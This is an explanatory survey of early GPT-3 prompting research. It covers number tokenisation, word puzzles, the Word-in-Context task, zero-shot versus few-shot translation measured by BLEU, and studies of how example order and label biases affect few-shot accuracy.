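Regular tokens are not always enough for accurate addition. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, tested a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, with three solved examples in the prompt and 100 pairs of numbers for each length. When they put a separator between individual digits, the model failed at sums it could do in the ordinary format. It recovered much of its accuracy when the examples showed each column and carry. Separating every digit makes the tokens completely regular, but the model had probably seldom seen sums written that way. Brockman's commas made the tokens more regular while keeping a format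 common on the web. Akyürek and Akyürek advise caution about some of their results, which need more data and randomisation.

Developers have mostly replaced GPT-3's way of encoding numbers. In Singh and Strouse's survey of models up to early 2024, Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama 1 and 2 and Mistral's model gave each digit its own token. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used groups of up to three digits, while Anthropic's Claude 2.1 still had irregular number tokens. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the grouping than GPT-3.5, and both could convert between formats. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 repeat a problem with commas before answering, it regained the accuracy it had lost. Current assistants often write out a calculation or run a program for it, so their users seldom need to think about commas.

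### Anagrams and rhyme

OpenAI's researchers noted in the GPT-3 paper that their encoding made some word puzzles harder. Tokens cover large parts of words, so a model that unscrambles letters must also work out which letters its tokens contain. Given 100 solved examples, GPT-3 solved 15.1% of anagrams like "skicts", in which only the first and last letters are in place, and 0.4% of words spelled backwards. Unscrambling also requires searching among possible words, so the encoding is not the only difficulty.

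Branwen found that GPT-3 seemed to do considerably better on anagrams when he put spaces between the letters. With spaces, the scrambled word and its solution consist of the same tokens in a different order, whereas without them the two may have no tokens in common. He reported a similar improvement with acrostics, poems whose first letters spell a word, and with some letter analogies of the form "abc is to abcd as ijk is to what?" Spacing the letters roughly triples the number of tokens, which mattered because GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens. Branwen published no success rates for these puzzles, so the size of the effect is unknown.

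Rhyme was a harder test of his explanation. Two words that sound alike may have entirely different tokens, even if they are also spelled alike, so GPT-3 would have to learn from examples which tokens rhyme, almost one pair at a time. Branwen therefore predicted that no prompt would make it rhyme fluently. Many API users tried to prove him wrong, and he reports that they all failed. GPT-3 could produce common rhymes it had memorised, but not new ones or rhymes for words a user specified.

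These failures are stronger evidence than most of those reported in 2020, because the people searching for a working prompt wanted to find one. But nobody recorded how many prompts they tried, and only Branwen judged the results.

Branwen's attempts to fix GPT-3's rhyming are a problem for this explanation. If the encoding merely hid the sounds of words, a prompt that showed the sounds should have helped, as spaces had with anagrams. Branwen wrote out rhyming pairs in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which GPT-3 had learned for a surprising number of words, and tried several positions and spacings, but none clearly improved the rhymes. One possible reason is that rhyme also requires planning. A poet has to choose a line that can end on a suitable word, and seeing how the last word sounds does not help with that.

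Branwen also expected larger models with the same kind of encoding to improve only slightly. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, still could not write rhyming verse. Later chat models also read pieces of words but rhyme readily on request, so the encoding must make rhyme hard to learn rather than impossible.

### Word-in-Context

GPT-3's worst result among the eight SuperGLUE tasks was on Word-in-Context, and encoding does not explain it. In this task, a model reads two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word has the same sense in both. For example, the answer is no for "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". The answer is yes for half the pairs, so guessing is right 50% of the time. People score only about 80% because some of the distinctions are subtle.

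OpenAI's prompt gave the two sentences and asked whether the word was used in the same way in both. With 32 solved examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set, and other phrasings did not help.

The researchers suggested that GPT-3's architecture might be the reason. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so its internal representation of a word can draw only on earlier text. When it processes "admit" in the first sentence, it has not yet read the second. Bidirectional models such as Google's BERT use the text on both sides of every word, which Brown and colleagues thought could give them an advantage on tasks that require looking back and comparing two pieces of text. BERT scored 69.6% on the same test set after fine-tuning.

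### Brockman's three steps

At the beginning of August 2020, Brockman split the task into three API requests, all to davinci at temperature 0.

The first request asks GPT-3 what the word means in the first sentence. The prompt presents the sentence as something Tom said, followed by someone asking him what the word specifically meant, and ends just before his answer. GPT-3 completes it with a synonym or two. Ten examples of the same kind come before the new sentence, with separate sets for nouns and verbs. GPT-3 also wrote the definitions in these examples. Brockman marked four of the twenty as bad, including one that defined "to classify" as "to classify", but left them all in for the final run.

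In the second request, GPT-3 defines the word as used in the second sentence, with the first definition still in the prompt. Brockman hoped GPT-3 would repeat that definition if the sense was the same and give a different one if it was not. He added a slight penalty on tokens that had already appeared, to make a new definition a little more likely.

The last request begins with eight solved comparisons. It then gives only the two definitions, one attributed to Tom and the other to Jerry, followed by the question "Are Tom and Jerry basically saying the same thing here?"

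In a trial on the training set, GPT-3 defined "make" as "create" or "produce" in "What do you make of his remarks?" and as "sew" or "stitch" in "Make a dress". It then correctly said that Tom and Jerry disagreed. The first definition is wrong, since the question is about interpreting remarks, but the answer did not depend on getting it right. For "came to an inglorious end" and "The end was exciting", GPT-3 wrote "conclusion" both times and answered yes. The dataset counts these as different senses, though many readers would probably consider them the same.

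Brockman ran the procedure on all 638 pairs in the development set, and it got 442 (69.3%) right. It scored 71.6% on nouns and 65.4% on verbs.

### Why the reported scores differ

Branwen wrote that better prompting could raise GPT-3 above 70% on this task. In Brockman's run, that figure is correct for nouns but slightly too high for the full set, unless Branwen had seen a later version.

A larger discrepancy appeared when Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, returned to the task. He tested the original davinci with three new prompt formats and got 60%, 57% and 55%. To see which of these results differ from guessing, we can compare them with the typical error of a guesser on 638 pairs:

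$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{638}}\approx 2.0\%$$

This quantity is called the standard error. A guesser's score falls more than two standard errors from 50% about one time in twenty, and more than five standard errors away less than once in a million. The table applies this measure to davinci's results on the development set, including OpenAI's own.

| Prompt | Correct | Standard errors from 50% |
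|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one example | 48.6% | −0.7 |
| OpenAI, 32 examples | 55.3% | +2.7 |
| Brockman 2020, three requests | 69.3% | +9.7 |
| Brockman 2023, plain text | 60% | +5.1 |
| Brockman 2023, JSON | 57% | +3.5 |
| Brockman 2023, code | 55% | +2.5 |
| Brockman 2023, code without examples | 47% | −1.5 |

The 60% is therefore well above chance, but it is not clearly better than OpenAI's 55.3%, because both figures have a standard error of about two points. OpenAI's few-shot prompt also scored higher on the development set than on the test set. If the researchers chose the prompt's wording by its development-set score, some of that difference would have been luck.

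The same concern applies to Brockman's 69.3%. A note in his code gives 67.2% for what appears to be an earlier run, so he was probably revising the prompts and checking them on the same pairs. Choosing the best of a few versions might add a point or two, but not nineteen. A run on the test set would have shown how much it added.

The gap between 69% and 60% most likely comes from the change of method. The 2023 prompts used a single request. OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023) prints samples of all three formats. In each sample, ten solved examples explain the word's meaning in both sentences and then give a verdict, and GPT-3 had to do the same for a new pair. The final request in 2020 left out the sentences and showed GPT-3 eight comparisons between short definitions.

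The examples may also have contained a mistake. The plain-text sample correctly labels the two uses of "admit" as dissimilar, while the JSON and code samples label them as similar. If the prompts that Brockman ran had this error, it could have lowered the JSON and code scores a little. No one reran the 2020 procedure alongside the new prompts, and OpenAI withdrew the original davinci in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer make the comparison.

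Later models scored higher with a single request. OthersideAI lists a best score of 69% for text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3 with further training, and 75% for GPT-4. The original davinci had also reached 69%, but with three requests. Brockman warns that the later models' training data may have included the development set.

The list also shows that text-davinci-002 scored 39% with the plain-text prompt and 65% with the code prompt. Random guessing would score about 50%, and 39% is more than five standard errors below that, so the lower score cannot be a measure of ability. Either the model's answers were systematically reversed or the scoring program failed to read many of them. In OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 without examples scored 0% on Word-in-Context at every model size, presumably because its completions never matched the expected form.

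### Was the obstacle architecture, size or the prompt?

Brockman's 2020 result is consistent with OpenAI's architectural explanation, because his procedure never required GPT-3 to compare the word's use in two full sentences at once. It turned each sense into a short definition, which made the comparison easy, and sometimes the two definitions were identical. GPT-3 may have been bad at the direct comparison, but it had enough information about word senses to do the task, and an application that could make three requests could use that information.

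Brockman supplied the plan, so 69.3% is a score for davinci and his procedure together. But the plan was the same for every pair and contained no information about the answers, which makes the score fairer evidence than a dialogue in which the user reacts to each mistake. However, many of the sentences come from dictionaries, and GPT-3 may have seen them in training next to their definitions. Asking it to define the word would make better use of that memory than asking a yes-or-no question.

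*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) offered a different explanation, which was that the models were too small. The paper surveys tasks on which small models perform at chance and larger ones suddenly do better, including Word-in-Context. With one solved example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance at any size, but PaLM did at 540 billion parameters, about three times the size of GPT-3. Like GPT-3, PaLM reads from left to right, so the result counts against the idea that the task needs a bidirectional model.

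Wei and colleagues' measurements agree with OpenAI's, which also put davinci at chance with one example. The measurements show how large a model must be to answer directly from a single example. Brockman had got davinci far above chance two years earlier, so the task as a whole did not require a model of PaLM's size. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that later work might give smaller models an ability first seen in larger ones.

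## Zero-shot prompts against few-shot prompts, February 2021

Brockman's prompts for Word-in-Context contained solved examples at every step. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested whether GPT-3 needs examples for a task it can already do. They had it translate French into English and concluded that zero-shot prompts can "significantly outperform" few-shot ones. They also proposed a theory of what examples do and described methods for writing prompts.

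Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell got their access to GPT-3 from OpenAI, and they build on posts by Branwen, Sabeti, Robertson and KaryoKleptid.

### How BLEU scores a translation

A sentence has many good translations, so researchers usually score a system by comparing its output with a reference translation. The most common measure is BLEU, which counts how many word sequences in the output also occur in the reference. Let $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ be the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match, $c$ the number of words in the output and $r$ the number in the reference. Then

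$$\text{BLEU}=100\cdot\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

The factor with $r/c$ lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. Without this factor, a system could score well by translating only the easy words. Researchers add up the counts for the whole test set before applying the formula, so a single number covers thousands of sentences.

Only an exact match with the reference scores 100, and good human translators would fall well short of that. Reynolds and McDonell used the 3,003 sentences of news text in the French-to-English test from WMT 2014, a translation workshop. The best systems built for translation score about 45 on this test, according to *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (Bawden and Yvon, 2023).

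BLEU also penalises anything a model writes after a good translation. If a model translates a 20-word sentence perfectly and then adds 20 unrelated words, the score falls from 100 to about 48, because only half of the single words and slightly less than half of the longer word sequences match the reference translation. A low BLEU score can therefore mean that the model translated badly, wrote something other than a translation, or translated well and then kept writing.

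### The prompts and their scores

Brown and colleagues had used two different formats for translation. In the zero-shot format, they asked a question that began "What is the English translation of" and ended with the French sentence and "A:". In the few-shot format, they dropped the question and wrote each French sentence followed by an equals sign and its translation. The difference between their zero-shot and few-shot scores therefore reflects the change in wording as well as the number of examples.

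Reynolds and McDonell wrote two new prompts. The "simple colon" prompt only names the languages:

```
French: [French sentence]
English:
```

The "master translator" prompt describes someone who is good at the job:

```
A French phrase is provided: [French sentence]
The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:
```

They ran both prompts on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller API engines, and also reran OpenAI's formats. The table shows the resulting BLEU scores alongside OpenAI's published scores for what they believed were the same model sizes.

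| Prompt | Babbage (assumed 6.7 billion parameters) | Curie (assumed 13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no examples, published | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI, 1 example, published | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI, 64 examples, published | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI, no examples, rerun | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI, 1 example, rerun | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI, 10 examples, rerun | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
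| Simple colon, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The colon prompt without examples beat OpenAI's format with ten examples by 5.4 points on Curie but lost to it by 1.6 points on Babbage. The master translator prompt beat the ten-shot format on both engines, but only by 1.4 points on Babbage. A gap that small could be due to chance, since Reynolds and McDonell give no margins of error and do not report how many of the 3,003 sentences they used.

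It is also unclear whether the praise in the master translator prompt helped. The prompt did better than the colon prompt on Babbage but slightly worse on Curie, and Reynolds and McDonell did not test it without "masterful" and "flawlessly".

### What the experiment supports

The ten-shot prompt was easier to beat than it should have been, because on both engines it scored lower in the rerun than OpenAI's published result with a single example. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that the API had changed or that they did not know all of OpenAI's settings. One likely cause is that the API did not offer beam search, which OpenAI had used for translation.

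Limits on the API also kept Reynolds and McDonell from running 64 examples. OpenAI's published score for 64 examples, 38.3 for the 13-billion-parameter model, is five points higher than the colon prompt's best zero-shot score. The experiment therefore shows that a zero-shot prompt beat their reproduction of the ten-shot prompt, but not that it beat OpenAI's published few-shot result. The published score is not a fair comparison either, because the colon prompt might also have done better with beam search.

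A comparison within the colon format avoids most of these problems, because only the number of examples changes. Ten examples raised the score by 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage. These small gains are the paper's best evidence that examples add little once the wording makes the task clear.

The wording mattered far more. Without examples, Curie scored 14.6 points higher with the colon prompt than with OpenAI's question. Anyone who tried only the question would have greatly underestimated how well Curie could translate.

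The test covered one language pair in one direction, and Reynolds and McDonell did not run it on davinci, the largest engine. They give budget and time as the reasons. They also claim that simple formatting changes improved most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts, particularly for question answering, but publish no figures for this.

Figures would have been useful, because the gaps between zero-shot and few-shot scores on question answering are large. Brown and colleagues reported that the largest GPT-3 scored 14.4% on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, with no examples and 41.5% with 64. Their prompt already used a plain "Q:" and "A:" format, so it is hard to guess how much a new format would have improved the score.

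Later writers often repeated the claim without these limits. Li (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Zero-shot Prompt Design for In-context Learning*, reports that carefully engineered zero-shot prompts can outperform few-shot prompts, but does not mention that the evidence came from one translation task on two small engines.

### The sizes of Babbage and Curie

Reynolds and McDonell warned that they had only inferred the sizes of the engines. Their guesses were too high. Later tests by Leo Gao of EleutherAI put Babbage at about 1.3 billion parameters and Curie at about 6.7 billion, so the comparison with the published scores has to use different models.

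| Engine | Published scores for the assumed size (0, 1 and 64 examples) | Published scores for the corrected size (0, 1 and 64 examples) | Best new zero-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 15.5, 31.6, 36.4 | 3.6, 27.0, 32.2 | 26.5 |
| Curie | 22.4, 31.4, 38.3 | 15.5, 31.6, 36.4 | 33.3 |

After the correction, the new prompts compare better with the published scores. On Curie, the colon prompt is 3.1 points below the published 64-shot score, rather than 5.0, and 1.7 points above the published one-shot score. On Babbage, the master translator prompt is within half a point of the published one-shot score but still 5.7 points below the 64-shot score.

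The correction also means that the rerun no longer matches OpenAI's published test. Without examples, OpenAI's question scored 15.9 on Babbage, much better than the 3.6 published for a model of Babbage's real size. The old labels had paired Babbage with a different model, which scored 15.5. With one example, the rerun did clearly worse than OpenAI's test.

Surplus text lowers BLEU, so a difference in where the two teams cut off the completions could explain the higher zero-shot score. This is only a guess, because Reynolds and McDonell do not describe their cut-off rule. Examples looked less useful in their rerun than in OpenAI's test.

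### Examples as a way to locate a task

Reynolds and McDonell use translation to argue for task location. Ten pairs of sentences contain a few hundred words, far too few to learn French from, so GPT-3 must get the vocabulary and grammar from its training. The examples can still show that the user wants a translation, as well as its direction and format.

This idea can be written as a formula, if we treat GPT-3 as though it first guessed the task and then did it:

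$$P(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{task}}P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt})\cdot P(\text{completion}\mid\text{task},\text{prompt})$$

The formula, which GPT-3 does not literally calculate, separates two ways an example might help. An example can make the right task more probable (task location) or improve the completion once the task is settled (learning). If a prompt without examples already makes translation almost certain, the task-location explanation predicts that adding examples will change little. This matches the result for the colon prompt, where adding ten examples changed little.

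The argument is convincing for French, but translation is an easy case because nobody could learn a language from ten sentences. Reynolds and McDonell claim only that GPT-3 is "often" not learning from its examples. They recommend examples for tasks that need an unusual format or are hard to describe. Jordan Singer's Figma notation was such a task.

The published advantage of 64 examples may arise because they make the task more certain than one line of instructions can. GPT-3 may also pick up how the reference translators punctuate and how literally they translate, which would be a modest form of learning. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and controlled tests of the general question came later.

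### Contamination from a single example

Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered the score by 5.7 points on Curie and 5.5 on Babbage. Reynolds and McDonell read the completions and found that GPT-3 had treated the content of the example as relevant to the next sentence, as if the two belonged to one story. They call this "semantic contamination" and say they saw it on a variety of tasks in prompts with few examples. They do not print or count the contaminated translations.

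With OpenAI's formats, one example raised the score on Curie from 18.7 to 24.1. The two results are compatible if an example both clarifies the task and brings in its own content. OpenAI's question left the task unclear, so the example and its new format helped more than they hurt, whereas the colon prompt already made the task clear, so adding an example mainly hurt. Ten unrelated examples have no single story connecting them, and the pattern they share is easier to recognise.

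A tester who saw the drop from zero examples to one might conclude that examples are useless and stop before trying ten. OpenAI's LAMBADA results had a similar dip at one example.

### Translations that GPT-3 did not attempt

An average score doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Reynolds and McDonell found that failures with OpenAI's zero-shot question were often "catastrophic", meaning that GPT-3 did not attempt a translation. Instead, it would continue with another French sentence, or with blanks or underscores like those a student might fill in on a French worksheet.

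OpenAI's scores at different model sizes fit this account. Without examples, the model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 21.2, the 6.7-billion model 15.5, and the largest, with 175 billion, 21.9. With 64 examples, scores rose steadily with size, from 35.1 for the 2.7-billion model to 41.4 for the largest. The largest model was evidently better at French than the smaller ones, but the zero-shot question did not elicit that ability.

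We can estimate how often GPT-3 would have to not attempt a translation for this to explain the whole gap. The estimate assumes that GPT-3 always attempts a translation with 64 examples, that its attempts are equally good with both prompts, and that its other completions are of normal length and match nothing in the reference. BLEU is then roughly proportional to the share of completions that attempt a translation. For the largest model, $21.9/41.4\approx 0.53$, so about 47% of the completions would have to be something other than a translation. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figure is about 42%.

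Reynolds and McDonell published no count to compare with these estimates, but they predicted that if testers removed the catastrophic failures, scores with no examples and scores with 64 would become much more similar. They expected scores with one example to remain clearly lower than both because of contamination.

### Later translation studies

Bawden and Yvon ran a closely comparable test on BLOOM, an open base model with 176 billion parameters that the BigScience project trained on 46 languages. They used the same French-to-English sentences. Their main prompt has the same two labels as the simple colon prompt, with an equals sign in place of the line break. BLOOM scored 15.5 without examples and 34.6 with one.

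BLOOM often translated the sentence and then kept writing. After an English translation, for instance, it added Spanish, German and Italian ones until it reached the length limit. When Bawden and Yvon removed everything after the first translation, BLOOM scored 37.2 without examples and 38.2 with one. OPT, a mostly English base model, rose from 15.5 to 33.2 without examples and from 24.6 to 33.2 with one. On this test, the example had helped mainly by getting the models to stop after the first translation.

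Reynolds and McDonell were therefore right that zero-shot outputs can contain good translations and still score low, but their description of the failures does not fit BLOOM. They had seen completions with no translation at all, whereas most of BLOOM's contained a translation along with too much other text. Bawden and Yvon also ran a language detector on the trimmed outputs. The table shows their results for BLOOM on the WMT tests.

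| Direction | BLEU, no example | BLEU, 1 example | Wrong language, no example | Wrong language, 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 37.2 | 38.2 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| English to French | 32.2 | 36.3 | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Hindi to English | 24.3 | 25.0 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| English to Hindi | 12.1 | 15.7 | 20.3% | 3.0% |

One example helped most in the two directions where BLOOM most often answered in the wrong language. Dividing each score by the share of outputs in the right language gives a rough score for the sentences that BLOOM tried to translate. The advantage of one example then shrinks from 3.6 points to about 1.0 for English to Hindi, and from 4.1 to about 2.5 for English to French. Much of the remaining gap on these tests therefore comes from sentences that BLOOM didn't try to translate, as Reynolds and McDonell predicted.

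Other datasets fit the prediction less well. On Flores-101, a set of sentences translated into 101 languages, BLOOM's trimmed English-to-French score was 26.9 without examples and 49.3 with one. On DiaBLa, a set of informal dialogues, its French-to-English score rose from 22.9 to 41.4. Wrong-language answers might account for some of these gains, but the counts Bawden and Yvon discuss are for WMT.

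The same study supports the criticism of OpenAI's zero-shot question. Bawden and Yvon compared seven prompts, and the one modelled on that question gave the worst results overall. When BLOOM was asked to translate into French with this prompt and no examples, about half of its outputs were not in French. That is close to the 42% to 47% of translations that GPT-3 must have left unattempted if the failure explanation is right, although the model and the direction of translation are different.

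Wording mattered much less when the prompt included an example. For French to English, BLOOM's scores on untrimmed output ranged from 10.3 to 26.8 across the seven prompts without examples and from 33.1 to 36.6 with one, so even the worst one-shot prompt beat the best zero-shot prompt. For a user who can't try many prompts or trim the output, adding an example is an easy way to limit the effect of bad wording.

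### What an example contributes to a translation

Bawden and Yvon also had BLOOM translate Bengali into English after one French-to-Arabic example, which can't teach a model anything about Bengali or English. BLOOM's raw score was 8.4, compared with 29.9 after a Bengali-to-English example, mostly because it wrote surplus text. Trimming that text raised the score to 28.0, 1.9 points below the score with the Bengali-to-English example. This strongly supports task location, although COMET, a more sensitive measure of quality, showed a larger drop.

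The prediction about single examples failed. After trimming, one example usually raised BLOOM's score and never lowered it on any of the three datasets. One possible reason is that Bawden and Yvon separated the example from the new sentence with a row of hash signs. Reynolds and McDonell's colon prompt used only a blank line, which also separates paragraphs within a story.

Contamination does occur. In one test, Bawden and Yvon used the previous line of a dialogue as the example. In one case, the previous line led BLOOM to mistranslate the French word "glace", which can mean ice cream or mirror. In another, the previous line mentioned girls, and BLOOM correctly used the feminine French word for "they". Across the dataset, using the previous line made no clear difference, perhaps because the good and bad effects cancelled out.

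By contrast, T0 and mT0, which other researchers had fine-tuned on many tasks written as prompts, did worse on French to English translation with one example than with none. mT0's score fell from 32.9 to 30.0. These models had already learned to do a task from a description, so an example helped less.

Bawden and Yvon summarise similar studies of other models. Vilar and colleagues (2022) found that the choice of prompt stopped mattering for Google's PaLM once it was given examples. They also found that using more than five examples brought little further gain, but that the quality of the examples had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the Chinese-English model GLM-130B kept improving with up to 20 examples, and that monolingual examples made it perform worse.

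Moslem and colleagues (2023) found that text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, translated better when given past translations of similar sentences, and better still when also given the right translations of specific terms. Those terms can supply information the model may not have, so the examples did more than locate the task. Task location explains why BLOOM could translate Bengali after an example in Arabic, but not why translations improve with the quality of the examples.

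### Two scores for a benchmark

Reynolds and McDonell recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without catastrophic failures when testers can tell a failed attempt from no attempt. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions, gets 48 right, and writes something irrelevant for the other 40. It scores 48% overall and 80% on the questions it attempted. A user of this prompt would get the lower score, but the gap between the two suggests that a clearer prompt might help.

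The higher figure can overstate the model's ability if it mostly skipped the harder questions. The tester also has to define an attempt before looking at the answers, or they may count inconvenient mistakes as unattempted. The BLOOM study showed that, for translation, a language detector and a rule for trimming the output automate most of this work.

Scoring the two kinds of failure separately does not always reveal an ability. On Word-in-Context, separate scores would have exposed the formatting problem that probably caused GPT-3's 0% without examples, but it took Brockman's three-step procedure to show that davinci could do the task.

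Reynolds and McDonell also suggest using language models to grade open-ended answers, because GPT-3 seemed better at detecting bizarre passages than at avoiding them in its own output. They propose text-based games as a way to test planning, social intelligence and deception. They did not try either idea in the paper.

### Ways to specify a task

Most of the paper gives advice on writing prompts, based on experience rather than measurements. The shortest method is to specify the task directly, for example with the word "translate" or a fuller description of the desired result. The simple colon prompt also counts as direct specification, although it contains no verb. None of these prompts explains how to do the task, so they work only if GPT-3 can already do it.

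When a task is hard to describe, a user can demonstrate it with examples. Reynolds and McDonell warn that GPT-3 processes the examples as one continuous text, not separately as in fine-tuning. They advise using context to make clear that the examples are independent cases of the same task.

A user can also describe a character or situation that implies the desired behaviour. Reynolds and McDonell call this a "memetic proxy". For a moral judgement from a particular point of view, a user might ask for Mahatma Gandhi's or Ayn Rand's answer instead of listing principles. A request to be thorough and point out mistakes might produce a comic dialogue in which GPT-3 always finds the user wrong and becomes more and more exasperated. Reynolds and McDonell expect a conversation between a teacher and a student to be more reliable, because patience and correction are part of that situation.

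The most useful advice for testers in "Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" is to rule out unwanted continuations. The paper compares GPT-3 to a superposition of authors, since the model assigns probabilities to all the ways anyone might continue the text. A prompt that allows the desired completion isn't enough, because other completions may be just as likely.

Reynolds and McDonell illustrate this with a prompt that says "Translate French to English:" and gives a French sentence. GPT-3 most often fails by writing more French, because the passage to translate could be longer than one sentence. Adding a line break after the sentence or asking GPT-3 to translate "this French sentence" makes a translation more likely. Quotation marks around the sentence also help, though a quoted passage may itself contain dialogue. Adding the label "English:" after the sentence is safest because French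 text would seldom follow it. Reynolds and McDonell give no success rates for these changes, but the results with the colon prompt and OpenAI's question are consistent with the advice.

### Delayed verdicts

For questions that need reasoning, Reynolds and McDonell recommend prompts that get GPT-3 to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They suspect that having to answer immediately partly explains why GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some sections of a large multiple-choice test.

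Robertson and KaryoKleptid had guided GPT-3 by hand through calculations, which is impractical for a benchmark with thousands of questions. Reynolds and McDonell think that an opening such as "For a problem like this," is often sufficient, because GPT-3 has already learned many procedures for solving problems. The answer should come after the reasoning, because if GPT-3 gives it too early, the text that follows will tend to justify it whether or not it is right.

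A delayed answer is harder for a program to find, since GPT-3 may reason for any length of time and may never state a conclusion. The paper's solution is to use log-probabilities to calculate, after each token, how likely GPT-3 would be to continue with "Thus, the correct answer is". The program inserts the phrase where this probability is highest and lets GPT-3 complete it. Because the program can recognise the maximum only after the probability has started to fall, it has to generate a little text past that point and then go back.

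### Metaprompts

A metaprompt is a general opening that leads GPT-3 to write its own specific instructions for a problem. It can be a phrase as short as "This problem asks us to", or a template in which fixed text alternates with gaps for GPT-3 to fill. Reynolds and McDonell saw metaprompts as a way to avoid writing a new prompt for every task. They printed four examples and described three of them as runs on davinci at temperature 0.

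In one example, the function is $f(x)=x\cdot x$ and the question is what $f(f(3))$ equals. The correct answer is $f(9)=81$. The metaprompt is a proposal to solve the problem "by splitting it into steps". GPT-3 replied that $f(f(3))=f(3\cdot 3)=3\cdot 3\cdot 3=27$. It then correctly calculated $f(3)=9$, but again concluded that the answer was 27.

The paper does not mention this mistake, which illustrates the warning about early answers well. GPT-3 gave 27 as its answer in the first line. It later worked out the 9 it needed for the right answer, but did not use it and repeated 27.

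Two other examples use a question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in which the test-taker must find a pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". The right answer is "fledgling" and "experience", since a braggart lacks modesty and a fledgling lacks experience. With the step-splitting metaprompt, GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan, but the printed completion ends before GPT-3 carries it out. With a template that goes through the options one by one, the example ends after GPT-3 defines "fledgling" and "experience".

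The last example is a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that simulates whoever is best qualified to answer a question. GPT-3 picked Elon Musk to answer how humankind should make sure that artificial general intelligence is aligned. It then wrote that the narrator was surprised and had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The example stops when the narrator asks Musk the question.

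Therefore, none of the four examples shows GPT-3 reaching a correct answer. Li writes that later work proved that metaprompts, such as the one that splits a problem into steps, are significantly helpful. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell had a plausible reason to expect this but no accuracy figures to support it.

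## Controlled studies of prompt choice from 2021

Reynolds and McDonell compared a handful of prompts on one task. Other researchers soon ran GPT-3 on standard tests with dozens of prompts, varying one part of the prompt at a time to measure how much accuracy changed. They quantified what users had noticed in 2020. They also objected to the best scores, because researchers had often used many solved examples to find the prompts that produced them.

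### The order of the examples

A few-shot prompt requires choosing a format, the solved examples and their order. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues varied each in turn. Their main test was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model has to label Positive or Negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried the possible orders of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two examples, a negative review followed by a positive one, the model got 88.5% right, but swapping them lowered this to 51.3%.

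These figures come from the smallest GPT-3 model that Zhao and colleagues used, which they list at 2.7 billion parameters. It was probably the API's ada engine, which EleutherAI later matched to a model of about 350 million parameters. The larger davinci model was much more reliable on film reviews, averaging 93.6% with four examples, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between sets of examples. Its results were still unstable on harder tasks. It averaged 61.0% (standard deviation 10.9) on a four-way test of news topics and 45.2% (standard deviation 19.4) on a small test of whether one statement follows from another.

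Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested whether an order of examples that works well in a prompt for one model also works well for another. They put four film reviews in all 24 possible orders and ran each prompt on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next largest. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders were almost unrelated between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested, with a correlation of 0.05. Adding more examples raised the accuracy of the GPT-2 models but didn't reliably reduce the differences between orders.

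A user who copied a successful few-shot prompt from a blog post and ran it on another engine might therefore get a very different result. This could explain some disagreements in 2020 about whether GPT-3 was able to do a given task, but nobody went back to check.

### Three biases and a correction

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to three biases in the model. The first is majority-label bias, a tendency to give answers that are frequent in the prompt. If most of the examples are positive reviews, the model labels too many new reviews Positive. In a test of factual recall with four examples, 50.2% of the smallest model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, but only 24.7% of the correct answers were repeats.

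Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can be the stronger of the two. When three positive examples were followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative. Common-token bias is a tendency to output words that are frequent on the web, and it comes from training rather than the prompt. In a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

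Majority-label bias also explains why accuracy sometimes drops when a tester adds a single example, since the model tends to repeat that example's answer. Reynolds and McDonell had attributed a similar drop in translation performance to the example's content leaking into the next sentence. Translations have no labels, but in both cases the model copies something from the example that it should have ignored.

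The three biases usually shift all the probabilities in the same direction. For one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a high probability almost every time, so the usual rule of choosing the more probable label led to many mistakes. The probabilities still separated good reviews from bad ones quite well. When Zhao and colleagues counted a review as positive only if the probability of Positive exceeded 68%, accuracy on the validation set was 94%.

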